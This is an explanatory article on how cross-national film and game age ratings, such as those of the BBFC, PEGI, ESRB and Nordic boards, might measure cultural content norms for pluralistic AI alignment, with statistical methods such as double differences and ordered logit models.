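# Cross-national film and game ratings as a measure of cultural variation for pluralistic AI alignment

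## What do age ratings record, and why might they matter for AI models?

An age rating is a judgement of the youngest audience that a film or game suits. Public, industry or mixed rating boards issue these judgements for a country or region, and they often disagree about the same work. Ratings vary unusually widely for *The Sims 4*, a 2014 Electronic Arts game in which players run the daily lives of simulated people. It is rated 6 in Germany, according to the trade site PC Games Hardware. PEGI's *The Sims 4 Island Living*, a database page that covers the base game and its expansions, lists a rating of 12 for much of the rest of Europe. ESRB's *The Sims™ 4* lists the American rating as T for Teen, meaning 13 and up. In Russia, the game is rated 18+.

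ESRB and PEGI describe nearly the same content in *The Sims 4*. ESRB describes sex under the covers, with giggling and floating hearts, and fights inside a cloud. PEGI describes moving bed sheets and slapstick in a puff of smoke. Neither mentions whether the couple under the covers is a man and a woman, but the Russian rating depended on that. PinkNews' *Russia* (2014) quoted the game's official Russian Twitter account, which attributed the 18+ rating to law 436-FZ, and HuffPost UK's *Russia Bans Children From 'The Sims 4'* reported the same explanation from Electronic Arts.

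Russia's 2010 law on protecting children from harmful information, *О защите детей от информации, причиняющей вред их здоровью и развитию*, allows restrained depictions of sexual relations between a man and a woman in its 12+ and 16+ categories. Those categories make no such allowance for same-sex couples, and Article 5 now lists any display of "non-traditional" relations among the material barred to everyone under 18. That wording dates from December 2022, but a similar ban covering minors came before it, according to *New realities for media business in Russia*, a briefing by the law firm ALRUD.

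A matched title is a work that two or more boards have rated. Its content is roughly the same in each country, so differences in its ratings must come from the board, the law it operates under, or the wider society.

### A threshold, not a score

Audience scores on film sites average how much viewers liked a film, which has no bearing on its age rating. The rating is also narrower than many parents assume. Germany's games board, the USK, defines its rating as the age from which a game poses no concern for the protection of minors, and adds that the rating does not indicate whether the game has educational merit for them. A USK 6 therefore isn't a recommendation for six-year-olds. Guides for parents, such as those from the American non-profit Common Sense Media, do recommend ages, based on what suits a child's development. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026), a test of language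 models on film subtitles, keeps those recommendations separate from the national ratings for that reason.

Judging whether material is safe for children involves predicting how it will affect them. Russian law requires whoever assigns a rating to consider how children of a given age perceive the material and how likely it is to harm them. So a rating reflects both a belief about what harms children and a content norm, meaning a shared standard for which depictions are acceptable and for whom. Two countries could agree that nobody should terrify small children and still rate a film differently because they disagree about whether the film would terrify them.

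Game ratings now also cover features other than depicted content. Since 1 June 2026, PEGI has assessed newly submitted games for purchases, paid random items, penalties for not playing and unrestricted chat (PEGI, 2026). Paid random items bring an automatic 16, according to *All games with loot boxes will receive a minimum PEGI 16 rating* (Players, 2026), so a football game that sells random packs of player cards can be rated 16 without containing any violence. The USK also includes pressure to buy and risky chat functions among its possible reasons for a rating, whereas the ESRB entry for *The Sims 4* lists in-game purchases and user interaction separately from the content behind its T rating. Inferring norms about sex or violence from game ratings therefore requires checking the stated reasons as well as the rating itself. The date matters too, because PEGI began reclassifying some existing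 games in October 2026.

### Who decides, and with what force

Six bodies come up constantly in comparisons of this kind.

| Body | Where | Rates | Who runs it | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion Picture Association (MPA) | United States | films | the studios' trade association | G, PG, PG-13, R, NC-17 |
| British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) | United Kingdom | films, video | an independent non-profit body | U, PG, 12A/12, 15, 18 |
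| Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle der Filmwirtschaft (FSK) | Germany | films, video | film industry, with state representatives | 0, 6, 12, 16, 18 |
| Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) | North America | games | games industry | E, E10+, T, M, AO |
| Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) | most of Europe | games | games industry | 3, 7, 12, 16, 18 |
| Unterhaltungssoftware Selbstkontrolle (USK) | Germany | games | games industry, within a state framework | 0, 6, 12, 16, 18 |

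None of the six bodies is purely a state agency. New Zealand has such an agency, the Classification Office (Te Mana Whakaatu), which applies a 1993 statute. The ESRB is the clearest example of an industry board. The Classification Office's *Game on*, a guide to foreign ratings, describes it as self-regulatory, while the security company Kaspersky's guide *How are age-based gaming ratings set?* mistakenly calls it a state organisation.

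The FSK combines industry ownership with state involvement. FSK's *All information and services at a glance* explains that it belongs to the umbrella organisation of the German film industry. But the youth protection authorities of the German states keep permanent representatives there, and the FSK says its ratings count as administrative acts under the Youth Protection Act. Germans call the arrangement for games "regulated self-regulation". According to klicksafe's *What is youth media protection?*, the state writes the legal framework and the industry's own bodies apply it.

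Russia's system for games fits none of these. Under Article 6 of the country's law, producers and distributors classify their own products, and they can call on experts. So the publisher or its distributor, rather than a ratings board, would have given *The Sims 4* its 18+ rating, interpreting the statute with penalties in mind.

Legal force varies as much as ownership. An ESRB rating is advice to parents, but few shops will stock a game rated AO, according to the Classification Office. In Germany, companies may sell films and games only in line with the rating, according to the town of Heidenheim's *Image carriers*. A younger child may still watch a film rated 12 in a German cinema if an adult comes along, the parents' site Elternguide.online explains. PEGI ratings have the force of law in the United Kingdom and some other countries but are only guidance elsewhere, and PEGI still lists its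 legal grounding as an open question. A careful rater might well hesitate longer over a 16 rating that bars fifteen-year-olds than over one that only warns their parents.

A company that dislikes the rating it expects can also cut the offending shots and resubmit the film to get a lower age rating. The rating then applies to the cut version, so two boards that seem to disagree about a film may have rated different versions of it.

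A title that is refused a rating cannot legally be sold or screened. New Zealand banned the game *Manhunt 2*, and the Classification Office gives the ban as the extreme counterpart of an American AO rating. Under Russia's 2022 amendments, films with what the authorities call "LGBT propaganda" cannot get a distribution certificate, ALRUD reports. Refusal is the strongest disapproval a country can express, but it appears in ratings data as a blank. Mild games can also be blank, because New Zealand does not rate games that are unlikely to need a restriction. Its statute also usually covers only physical copies.

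### Three kinds of pluralism in a model

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly train them on people's preferences between possible answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits a model to an average person and treats disagreement between people as noise. They argue instead for pluralistic alignment, which aims for models that can represent differing human values, and they define three forms of it. Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 works, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

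Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model answers with the whole range of reasonable positions, such as expanding a policy broadly, expanding it with exemptions, or leaving it as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question $x$ is the set of all such answers. A badly drawn window creates false balance by presenting a fringe view as one side of a debate.

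Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a perspective on request. The model receives a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and its answer has to follow faithfully from $a$, not merely change when $a$ changes. For example, a model told to put people with limited mobility first should reason about car-free streets from that priority. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats fitting models to particular cultures as a form of steerable pluralism. However, somebody has to decide which attributes are allowed, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad ones can hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent.

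Distributional pluralism is about frequencies. If half of a population wants more car-free streets, the model should give that answer about half the time. In the notation of Wu and Bodhwani,

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ for a reference group $g$, and the right side is the share of people in that group who give it. The choice of group matters a great deal. They construct a case with two equal groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50% perfectly, and is wrong by 60 percentage points about each.

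Age ratings suit some of these three purposes better than others. A board publishes one rating per title and doesn't report how many parents would have decided differently, so ratings cannot supply the right-hand side of that equation for a country's public. They seem more useful for steering, with the country as the attribute. They could also provide concrete evidence for an Overton answer. If asked whether *The Sims 4* suits a ten-year-old, a model might report that Germany rates it for ages 6 and up and PEGI for 12 and up, and explain the basis for each rating.

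### From ratings to model behaviour

The proposal is that different countries' ratings of the same content may reveal their content norms, and that developers could use those norms in models that serve many countries. Little published work connects age ratings with AI alignment, but ratings are plentiful. The FSK alone reviews more than 12,000 works a year, and Nayeem and colleagues have assembled 1,012 films that each carry ratings from the same ten countries, including Brazil and South Korea. Developers could instead write the norms by hand. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how safely chatbots answer children, does this with rules for each country based on material from the Pew Research Center, UNICEF and similar bodies. Ratings are attractive because somebody in each country had to make a decision about a specific piece of content, usually one with consequences.

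Getting from there to a model's behaviour takes three inferences, and each can fail separately.

An age rating sometimes plausibly reflects how the board regards what is on the screen. The Classification Office rates the *Assassin's Creed* games R13 to R16 because their mostly historical setting and dramatised action limit the impact, and it reports that PEGI rates every one of them 18. The two boards seem to differ over how much stylised violence matters, but one series is not enough to tell whether a board is strict about violence in particular or rates everything high. That takes many titles and a statistical model. In other cases the rating reflects a cut, a loot box or a statutory clause. Russian law, for example, bars children from anything produced by a designated "foreign agent", whatever it contains. The FSK (2021) warns cinema-goers in a leaflet that the principles behind German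 ratings are not necessarily comparable with those of other countries, and Nayeem and colleagues keep their ten rating scales separate for much the same reason.

Inferring public values from ratings assumes that a board's standards track those of the people it serves. The boards encourage this assumption. The USK (2022), for example, says that social values and norms naturally enter its criteria, but in the same passage it names legislation, research and its own record of more than 53,000 game examinations, any of which could make a rating differ from public opinion. PEGI presents a harder problem because its ratings apply in 41 countries, by the Classification Office's count, and a single rating shared by all of them can't show how any two differ.

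It is also unclear how far parents see the boards as speaking for them. In a survey of 5,114 European parents whose children play games, PEGI found that 79% recognised its labels. Half of those asked about using the labels said they always follow them. But 52% of parents wanted the final say over what their child plays, and only 11% would accept an outside body that they could not overrule. So the labels are familiar and fairly widely used, but parents might have drawn the lines in different places. A national rating would in any case hide disagreement among parents in the same country. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that a country is not the same as a culture.

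No amount of data can settle the inference from what the public thinks to how a model should behave. Even if the Russian 18+ rating matched what most Russians think about children and same-sex couples, a developer would still have to decide whether a model should treat such couples as adult material for users in Russia. Sorensen and colleagues accept that there may be attributes to which nobody should steer a model, and the rules in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* apply only where they do not override universal safeguards for children. Rating boards also have children in mind when they judge finished works that anyone of the right age may buy or watch, whereas a chatbot user is often an adult who has asked for something in particular.

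## How can disagreements over the same title be turned into a measure?

The usual way to start separating a board's general strictness from its objections to particular content is an additive model. For title $i$ and board $b$,

$$R_{ib} = \mu + s_i + a_b + e_{ib}.$$

Here $R_{ib}$ is the rating, written as a minimum age, and $\mu$ is the average over all titles and boards. The severity $s_i$ is whatever raises a title's rating everywhere. The board's strictness $a_b$ is its tendency to rate all titles higher or lower than other boards do. The remainder $e_{ib}$ is everything else, including any special objection the board has to the title.

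*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) starts from the same equation, with individual raters in place of boards. The raters come from different countries and judge whether text and AI-generated images are safe. Many of them share a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar average answers in the World Values Survey, so the model can separate a rater's own harshness from the zone's. A country normally has only one film board, so the board's ratings alone can't show whether its strictness comes from the country or from the few people who rated the films.

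### Why strictness is not enough

*International comparison* (2016), from the Slovenian classification site Gledoskop, lists ratings for twelve films from 2014 in seven European countries. Four of the countries appear here, with the British PG counted as age 10 and 12A as age 12.

| Film | UK | Austria | Denmark | Sweden | UK minus Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maleficent* | PG | 10 | 11 | 11 | −1 |
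| *A Million Ways to Die in the West* | 15 | 14 | 11 | 11 | +4 |
| *Edge of Tomorrow* | 12A | 12 | 11 | 11 | +1 |
| *Transformers: Age of Extinction* | 12A | 12 | 11 | 11 | +1 |
| *The Purge: Anarchy* | 15 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| *Deliver Us From Evil* | 15 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| *Sin City 2* | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | +3 |
| *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes* | 12A | 12 | 11 | 11 | +1 |
| *Sex Tape* | 15 | 14 | 7 | 7 | +8 |
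| *Dracula Untold* | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| *Lucy* | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| *The Expendables 3* | 12A | 16 | 11 | 15 | −3 |

Gledoskop doesn't label its columns by country, but its legend lists the seven boards in order, and the categories in the columns fit that order. Only the third column contains PG and 12A, which are British. The last two contain only 7, 11 and 15. *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) gives these steps for Sweden, and Denmark uses the same ones. Swapping the two Nordic columns would change the ratings of only one film, *The Expendables 3*.

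Two boards can be equally strict on average and still disagree about which films are bad for children. The British and Austrian averages are both 13.8, but Austria gave the action film *The Expendables 3* a 16 while the UK gave it a 12A, and the UK was stricter on *Sin City 2*.

Measured strictness also depends on which films are in the sample. British ratings average 1.2 years above Swedish ones across these twelve films, but the gap falls to 0.5 without *Sex Tape*. The model's estimate of overall strictness therefore reflects strictness about the mix of films the researcher collected.

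### Cancelling strictness with a second film

A second film can remove strictness from the comparison. Take *The Purge: Anarchy*, a thriller about a night on which all crime is legal, and *Sex Tape*, a comedy about a couple whose home-made sex video gets out. Subtracting the Swedish rating of a film from the British one cancels the film's severity, because $s_i$ appears in both. That leaves the difference in strictness plus remainders. Doing the same for the other film and subtracting again cancels the strictness too:

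$$D = (R_{\text{Purge, UK}} - R_{\text{Purge, SE}}) - (R_{\text{Tape, UK}} - R_{\text{Tape, SE}}) = (15-15)-(15-7) = -8.$$

The British board was eight years stricter on *Sex Tape* than the Swedish board, relative to the two boards' ratings of *The Purge: Anarchy*. This figure is a double difference, and the Danish ratings give the same one.

The calculation compares two films, and *Sex Tape* (2014) contains more than sex, so the result doesn't establish that the British mind sex more and violence less. The BBFC's entry for the film warns of sex and strong sex references, and also of drug use and "very strong language". Australian Classification, which scores six kinds of content separately, puts both the film's sex and its language at the level of its MA 15+ category. The British 15 may therefore be due in good part to the swearing, which Danish and Swedish children would have heard in a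 foreign language, if at all.

A result of −8 could also arise by chance. Leenders and Eliashberg fitted a related model to film ratings from nine countries between 1996 and 2000, with a separate intercept for each film. Its residual variance was 9.76, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.1 years for a single rating. A double difference contains four residuals. If these are independent, its standard deviation is twice as large, about 6.2 years, so a result of −8 would not be unusual. The residual variance probably overstates the noise, since it also includes any real national tastes that the model left out. Still, at that level it would take about forty separate pairs of films to bring the standard deviation of the average down to one year. *Sex Tape* also has the widest gap between the UK and Sweden of any film in the table, and choosing the most striking example after looking at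 the data tends to overestimate the effect.

### Years, steps and reversals

Ages look like ordinary numbers, but each board chooses from a short menu of them. The double difference can use positions on the menu instead. A 15 is the fourth of the five British cinema categories. The Nordic scale runs all ages, 7, 11, 15, so 15 is again the fourth step and 7 is the second. The result is then

$$(4-4)-(4-2) = -2 \text{ steps}.$$

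With the other three ratings fixed, the Swedish board's choice for *Sex Tape* could only have produced a value of 0, −4, −8 or −15 years, so the eight-year figure is much less precise than it looks.

Germany shows how the menus can create differences by themselves. It gave *The Purge: Anarchy* a 16 and *Sex Tape* a 12, so the double difference between the UK and Germany is $(15-16)-(15-12) = -4$ years, or −1 step. One of those four years comes from *The Purge: Anarchy*, but the UK has no 16 and Germany has no 15, so the two boards may have agreed completely about that film. The problem is worse at the top of the scale. *Sin City 2* got an 18 in the UK and a 15 in Sweden, where 15 is the highest rating.

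Coarse menus could even produce the original −8 with no difference in norms. Suppose both countries consider *The Purge: Anarchy* more severe than *Sex Tape*. If the British 15 covers a wide band of severity and the Nordic scale splits that band into several categories, the two films will get the same rating in the UK and widely separated ratings in Sweden.

A reversal in how countries rank two films is harder to explain away. The UK rated *Sex Tape* 15 and *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes* 12A, while Denmark and Sweden rated them 7 and 11. No single ordering of the two films by severity can produce both results, regardless of how wide the categories are or which ages they carry. The BBFC (2014) lists moderate violence, threat and infrequent strong language in *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes*. Either the boards weigh such content differently against the sex and swearing in *Sex Tape*, or one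 of the ratings is odd for some other reason.

Leenders and Eliashberg give another example, from the 1990s. Australia rated the monster film *Godzilla* PG, which they count as 10, and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* M, which they count as 15. Sweden rated *Godzilla* 11 and the comedy suitable for all ages. The double difference is $(10-11)-(15-0) = -16$ years. This large figure depends heavily on counting "all ages" as zero. If the Swedish category counted as five instead, because very young children rarely go to the cinema, the result would be −11, and the two countries would still rank the films in opposite order.

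Converting ratings into years always involves choices. PG has no age attached, so Leenders and Eliashberg assigned it 10, because telephone interviews suggested that boards in the UK, the US and Australia used that age as a practical benchmark. Only one of the twelve British ratings in Gledoskop's table is a PG, yet counting it as 0 instead of 10 would shrink the average gap between the UK and Sweden from 1.2 years to 0.3. Leenders and Eliashberg also give the same age to Australia's separate M and MA categories. The force of a rating can also differ within one country. In the Danish Film Institute's entry for *Sex Tape*, the Danish rating is worded as a recommendation against viewing, whereas in its entry for *The Purge: Anarchy*, the rating is worded as permission from a certain age.

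### A weight for each kind of content

Boards can agree on an age for different reasons. *QwenSafe* (2026), a study of ratings for phone apps, reports that the Netflix app was rated 12+ on both Android and iOS. The only reason given on Android was in-app purchases, while the reasons on iOS included realistic violence, profanity and sexual content. A measure of content norms therefore needs data on what each title contains, preferably from a source other than the boards.

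Kids-In-Mind, an American review service, provides such information by describing how much sex, violence and profanity a film contains, and leaves parents to decide what age it suits. Price, Palsson and Gentile took content scores for more than 1,000 films from Kids-In-Mind and a similar service, Screen It, and estimated how much each kind of content counted towards a mature rating in different countries. The film database IMDb is another possible source. *From None to Severe* (2021), which predicts the severity of a film's content from its dialogue, uses the five headings of IMDb's guide for parents, which are sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes.

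Leenders and Eliashberg instead used the reasons that the American board, the MPA, gave for its ratings. They recorded whether each of nine ingredients was present, from violence to "thematic elements". This is convenient but somewhat circular, because the MPA's reasons reflect what Americans already think worth mentioning. Their model also gives violence the same weight in all nine countries. It can therefore explain why some boards are stricter overall, which was their question, but it can't show whether one board objects to violence more than another.

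An ordered model can. Let $x_{ik}$ be the score of title $i$ for content of kind $k$, such as violence or sex. Each board has its own content weights $w_{bk}$, where a content weight is how much one kind of content raises the board's rating when other content is held fixed. The severity of the title in the eyes of board $b$ is

$$Z_{ib} = \sum_k w_{bk}\,x_{ik} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ib},$$

where $u_i$ is severity that every board perceives but the scores miss, such as a bleak tone, and $\varepsilon_{ib}$ is noise. Nobody observes $Z_{ib}$. The board publishes a category, and the category goes up by one each time $Z_{ib}$ passes one of the board's thresholds $\tau_{b1} < \tau_{b2} < \dots$ In an ordered logit, the probability that the rating is category $c$ or lower is

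$$\Pr(R_{ib} \le c) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left[-\left(\tau_{bc} - \sum_k w_{bk}x_{ik} - u_i\right)\right]}.$$

An ordered probit uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve and usually leads to much the same conclusions. In both models, low thresholds represent overall strictness. Both treat ratings as an ordinal scale, meaning ordered categories whose steps need not be equal in size, so nobody has to decide what age a PG stands for.

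A board might, for example, put a weight of 0.5 on violence and 0.2 on sex, with a threshold of 4 between its 12 and its 15. If $u_i$ is zero, a film that scores 6 for violence and 5 for sex has $Z = 3 + 1 = 4$ before noise, so it is as likely to get a 12 or lower as a 15 or higher. Either two more points of violence or five more points of sex would raise $Z$ to 5 and cut the chance of a 12 or lower to about 27%. For this board, one point of violence has the same effect as two and a half points of sex.

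Adding everything up is itself an assumption, and it is wrong for at least one country. Under Kijkwijzer, the Dutch system, a coder answers questions about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and coarse language. Each subject yields an age, and the highest of those ages becomes the rating:

$$R_i = \max_k A_k(x_{ik}).$$

Under this rule, a film already rated 16 for violence can contain much more sexual content without its rating changing. A film with moderate amounts of every kind of content keeps the age rating for moderate content, whereas a weighted sum might put it in a higher category. If researchers fit a weighted sum to Dutch ratings anyway, the weight on sex will depend partly on how many of the sexual films in the sample were also violent. Films with only one kind of strong content are much more informative about how such a board rates.

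### Why raw weights do not compare across boards

If the ordered model gives one board a violence weight of 1.0 and another 0.5, the first board doesn't necessarily mind violence twice as much, because $Z$ has no natural unit. Doubling all of a board's weights and thresholds, together with the shared term $u_i$ and the noise, leaves every predicted probability the same. The software therefore has to fix the unit, which it does by setting the variance of the noise to 1 in an ordered probit and to $\pi^2/3$, about 3.3, in an ordered logit. When the analyst fits the boards separately, the unit is fixed separately for each board.

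The printed weight is the true weight divided by the amount of noise, $w_{bk}/\sigma_b$. Suppose two boards both have true weights of 2 on violence and 1 on sex. The first decides consistently, with $\sigma = 1$, so its printed weights are 2 and 1. The second is erratic, with $\sigma = 2$, so its printed weights are 1 and 0.5. The boards have the same norms, but someone comparing their printed weights directly would conclude that the second cares half as much about both violence and sex. Noise also includes any content that matters to the board but that nobody scored.

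Ratios avoid the problem because the unknown $\sigma_b$ cancels:

$$\frac{w_{b,\text{violence}}/\sigma_b}{w_{b,\text{sex}}/\sigma_b} = \frac{w_{b,\text{violence}}}{w_{b,\text{sex}}}.$$

Both of these boards have a ratio of 2. The ratio depends on how the scoring service defines a point of violence and a point of sex, but boards can still be compared because those definitions are the same for all of them. The ratio is unstable for boards that hardly react to sex. If the estimated sex weight drops from 0.10 to 0.05, which could easily be chance, the ratio doubles. The violence weight as a share of all the content weights combined is steadier, provided that no weight is negative.

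Comparing the weights themselves requires a further assumption to put all the boards on one scale. One option is to assume that all the boards are equally noisy, though this seems unlikely for boards of different sizes and procedures. Another is to fit all the boards together and assume that the shared severity $u_i$ affects each of them equally, so that their relative noise can be estimated from the data. This second assumption would fail if, for example, $u_i$ included innuendo that the scores missed and only some boards objected to.

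### What simple correlations miss

A simpler method is to correlate ratings with content. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows collected ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. He numbered each country's rating categories from mildest to strictest, then calculated the Pearson correlation between those numbers and his own measure of each film's sexual content, and did the same for violence. The method is easy to understand and works for many countries, but its results are also affected by things that have little to do with norms.

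The numbering of the ratings is a small problem, since a Pearson correlation treats every step as equal. Follows counted a British 18 as a five in his article on sex but as a six in *Which countries care most about violence in movies*, perhaps because he counted 12 and 12A separately in the later version.

A narrow range of ratings distorts the correlations more. Suppose a board decides purely on sexual content and has only two categories, restricted and unrestricted. If sex scores follow a bell curve and the board restricts the top-scoring half of films, the correlation between score and rating is 0.80. If it restricts only the top 5%, the correlation falls to 0.47, although sexual content still determines every decision. France gave nine of the twelve films in Gledoskop's table its lowest category. Correlations for a board like that will tend to be low for every kind of content.

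A board's correlation with one kind of content also depends on how much weight it gives to other kinds. Suppose that violence and sex are unrelated across films and vary equally, and that two boards both give sex a weight of 1 and have the same noise of 1. If the first board gives violence a weight of 1, its severity judgements correlate with sex at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, while if the second gives violence a weight of 3, its correlation with sex is only $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30. Follows found that the Nordic countries combine weak correlations for sex with strong ones for violence. Both results may arise because violence matters much more than sex to Nordic boards, so the weak correlations don't establish that the boards are indifferent to sex.

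Finally, some kinds of content occur together. If films with more sex also have more swearing, a board that objects only to swearing will appear to object to sex. If the correlation is 0.5 between sex and swearing and 0.6 between swearing and ratings, the spurious correlation between sex and ratings would be 0.3 in the simplest linear case. A model that includes both scores can separate their effects, but only if the sample includes films that have one without the other. *Glengarry Glen Ross* is ideal because, according to Kids-In-Mind, it got its American R for very heavy profanity and contains no sex, nudity or violence. *Pulp Fiction* is nearly useless here because it got its R for violence, sex and profanity at once.

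### Parallels in testing and survey research

In exam design, a question shows differential item functioning when two candidates of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. An arithmetic question about cricket scores, for instance, may be harder for children who have never seen the game. For age ratings, the title replaces the question and the board's overall strictness replaces ability. *Sex Tape* functions differently in the UK and Sweden if the two countries' boards would still rate it differently when they were equally strict about everything else.

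Examiners usually treat such a question as faulty and remove it. Here the aim is to find such cases, but the examiners' main difficulty remains. Comparing candidates from two groups requires some questions that work the same way for both, just as comparing the strictness of two boards requires titles on which their norms agree. Identifying those titles requires already knowing something about the norms. If Sweden were harsher than the UK on every film in a sample because all of them were violent, the difference would appear in the model as general strictness, and no single film would stand out. Only differences between kinds of content show up, which is another reason to prefer ratios.

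Survey researchers have a related technique, called anchoring vignettes, for comparing people who use the same answer categories differently. For example, "a lot of say" in government may mean different things in Mexico and China. When the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in both countries how much say they had, Chinese respondents reported more than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a man without clean water who cannot vote and believes that nobody in the government cares. They used differences in these ratings to measure how differently people used the scale. After they corrected for this, Mexican respondents ranked above Chinese respondents in how much say they had.

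The vignette method assumes that people apply the same standards to the imaginary person as to themselves, and that everyone understands the description in the same way and so sees the same level of whatever the survey measures. Using matched titles as vignettes would therefore mean assuming that boards see the same severity in a film, which is uncertain even though each board watches roughly the same film.

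Using titles with one dominant kind of content as reference points would partly solve this problem. *The Purge*, the film that preceded *Anarchy*, comes fairly close. Australian Classification lists its violence at the MA 15+ level, its language as moderate and its sex as mild, with no nudity or drug use. A cleaner design would have members of several boards rate short scenes that differ in a single respect, such as whether a stabbing draws blood. That would cost more than downloading existing ratings, and the raters would know that no real release depended on their answers.

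### Versions, dates and missing titles

All of these methods assume that the boards rated the same version of a title, but distributors often change a title for a particular board. *BBFC Cuts by the Year*, a list from the campaign site Melon Farmers, records that in 2014 the distributor of the Indian comedy *Aindhaam Thalaimurai Sidha Vaidhiya Sigamani* removed a minute of strong violence, including a man's arm being broken, to get a British 12A instead of a 15. Someone who scored the original film and looked up its British rating would wrongly conclude that the BBFC had allowed that violence at 12A.

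Negotiation over a rating can begin before the film is finished. According to the BBFC's case study of *Kingsman*, the distributor said it wanted a 15 and submitted a version with temporary music and incomplete effects. BBFC staff singled out a massacre in a church for its strong focus on blood and injury. The BBFC's entry for *The Equalizer* (2014) records under "Cuts" that the company had shown the film for advice and learned that an 18 was likely.

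Follows acknowledges that versions differ but doubts that this matters much across thousands of films, since few films with a great deal of sex lose all of it. But cuts are concentrated in films just above a rating threshold and remove whatever the local board objects to most, so they tend to make boards look more lenient about the content they are strictest about. The size of this error is unclear. Leenders and Eliashberg found similar differences between boards when they compared only films with the same running time in both countries. Leaving out films with bad language, which dubbing might have changed, also had little effect.

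Running time is a rough check, however, because a distributor can replace a shot without shortening the film, and an uncut film can be listed with a shorter running time. Australian and Danish records list *Sex Tape* at 94 minutes, while the BBFC lists it at about 91 with no cuts. European video traditionally plays about 4% faster than cinema film, which could account for most of the difference.

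Boards also change their standards. Melon Farmers noted that the BBFC's 2014 criteria added anti-social behaviour to the things that young children might copy. The BBFC has since revised its guidelines again, after a consultation with 12,000 people mentioned in its *A Guide to Sex*. In 2014 the highest Dutch category was 16, which *Sin City 2* received. Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing guide Dutch audiovisual classification system* now lists seven categories, including 14 and 18, so a film rated 16 in the Netherlands in 2014 might get an 18 today. Leenders and Eliashberg left the Netherlands out because its system changed during their study. A less drastic solution is to give each board new thresholds whenever its rules change, or to compare only ratings issued within about a year of each other.

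The remaining difficulty is which titles get into the data. Nayeem and colleagues started with 6,186 films from Kids-In-Mind's inventory and kept the 1,012 that had complete information, subtitles in six languages and a rating from every country. Complete coverage makes a fair test for language models, which was their purpose, but it biases the sample as a measure of norms. If any one of the ten boards refused to rate a film, or distributors never sent it there, the film is excluded for all ten. The films that remain are mostly ones that somebody thought would sell everywhere. If one country keeps out the most sexual films, the sample also loses the other countries' ratings of those films, which might have differed.

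Even without refusals, the set of matched titles differs between pairs of countries. In Leenders and Eliashberg's comparisons, the average American rating was 13.87 for films also released in Germany and 14.58 for films also released in Hong Kong. The American board applied the same standards to both sets, so the difference came entirely from the choice of films. Comparing Germany's average with Hong Kong's would therefore mix differences between the films with differences between the boards.

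An ordered model with a term for each title can use any title that at least two boards have rated, so the researcher doesn't have to discard titles with missing ratings. After separating known refusals from the other blanks, the researcher can code them as a category above the highest age.

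## What have comparisons of the same films and games found?

Scandinavian film boards raise their ratings sharply for violence and only slightly for sex, while Singapore's board does roughly the opposite. The two largest comparisons of film ratings both found this kind of contrast, although they measured it differently.

In a 2014 study of over 1,000 films, Price, Palsson and Gentile estimated how much weight countries' ratings gave to sex, violence and profanity. Scandinavian countries put the most weight on violence and the least on sex. The United States and the Asian countries put the most weight on sex. Among English-speaking countries, the US also put the most weight on profanity and the least on violence. Price and colleagues call the American priorities puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence.

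### Violence and sex side by side

Follows used simple correlations instead. He discusses the results for both violence and sex in six of his 44 countries. The last column below is the first correlation divided by the second.

| Country | Violence | Sex | Violence ÷ sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.74 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Sweden | 0.71 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| Denmark | 0.68 | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
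| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Singapore | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.7 |

A correlation depends on how widely a board spreads its ratings as well as on its norms. Dividing one of a country's two correlations by the other removes much of the effect of that spread, because both come from largely the same ratings. If violence and sex were unrelated across films, the result would be the ratio of the weights the board gives to them, with each kind of content measured in standard deviations.

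Violence and sex in films are probably correlated, and the ratio of their weights is sensitive to that. If violent films tended to contain slightly less sex, with a correlation of −0.2, the Swedish ratio would be about 2.5. With a correlation of +0.2, it would be nearly 38, because almost all of the Swedish board's apparent reaction to sex would be a reaction to violence in the same films. Singapore's ratio would only change from 0.8 to 0.5. In either case, the Swedish board gives violence more weight than sex and Singapore's gives it less, but the Swedish figure of 4.4 is unreliable because it assumes no correlation.

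Japan may resemble Singapore. Follows found the strongest correlation with sex in Singapore, at 0.59, with Hong Kong close behind at 0.54. For violence, a reader commenting on the Follows article wasn't surprised to see Japan "near the bottom of that list", having recently seen the action film *Furiosa* there with a PG-12 rating.

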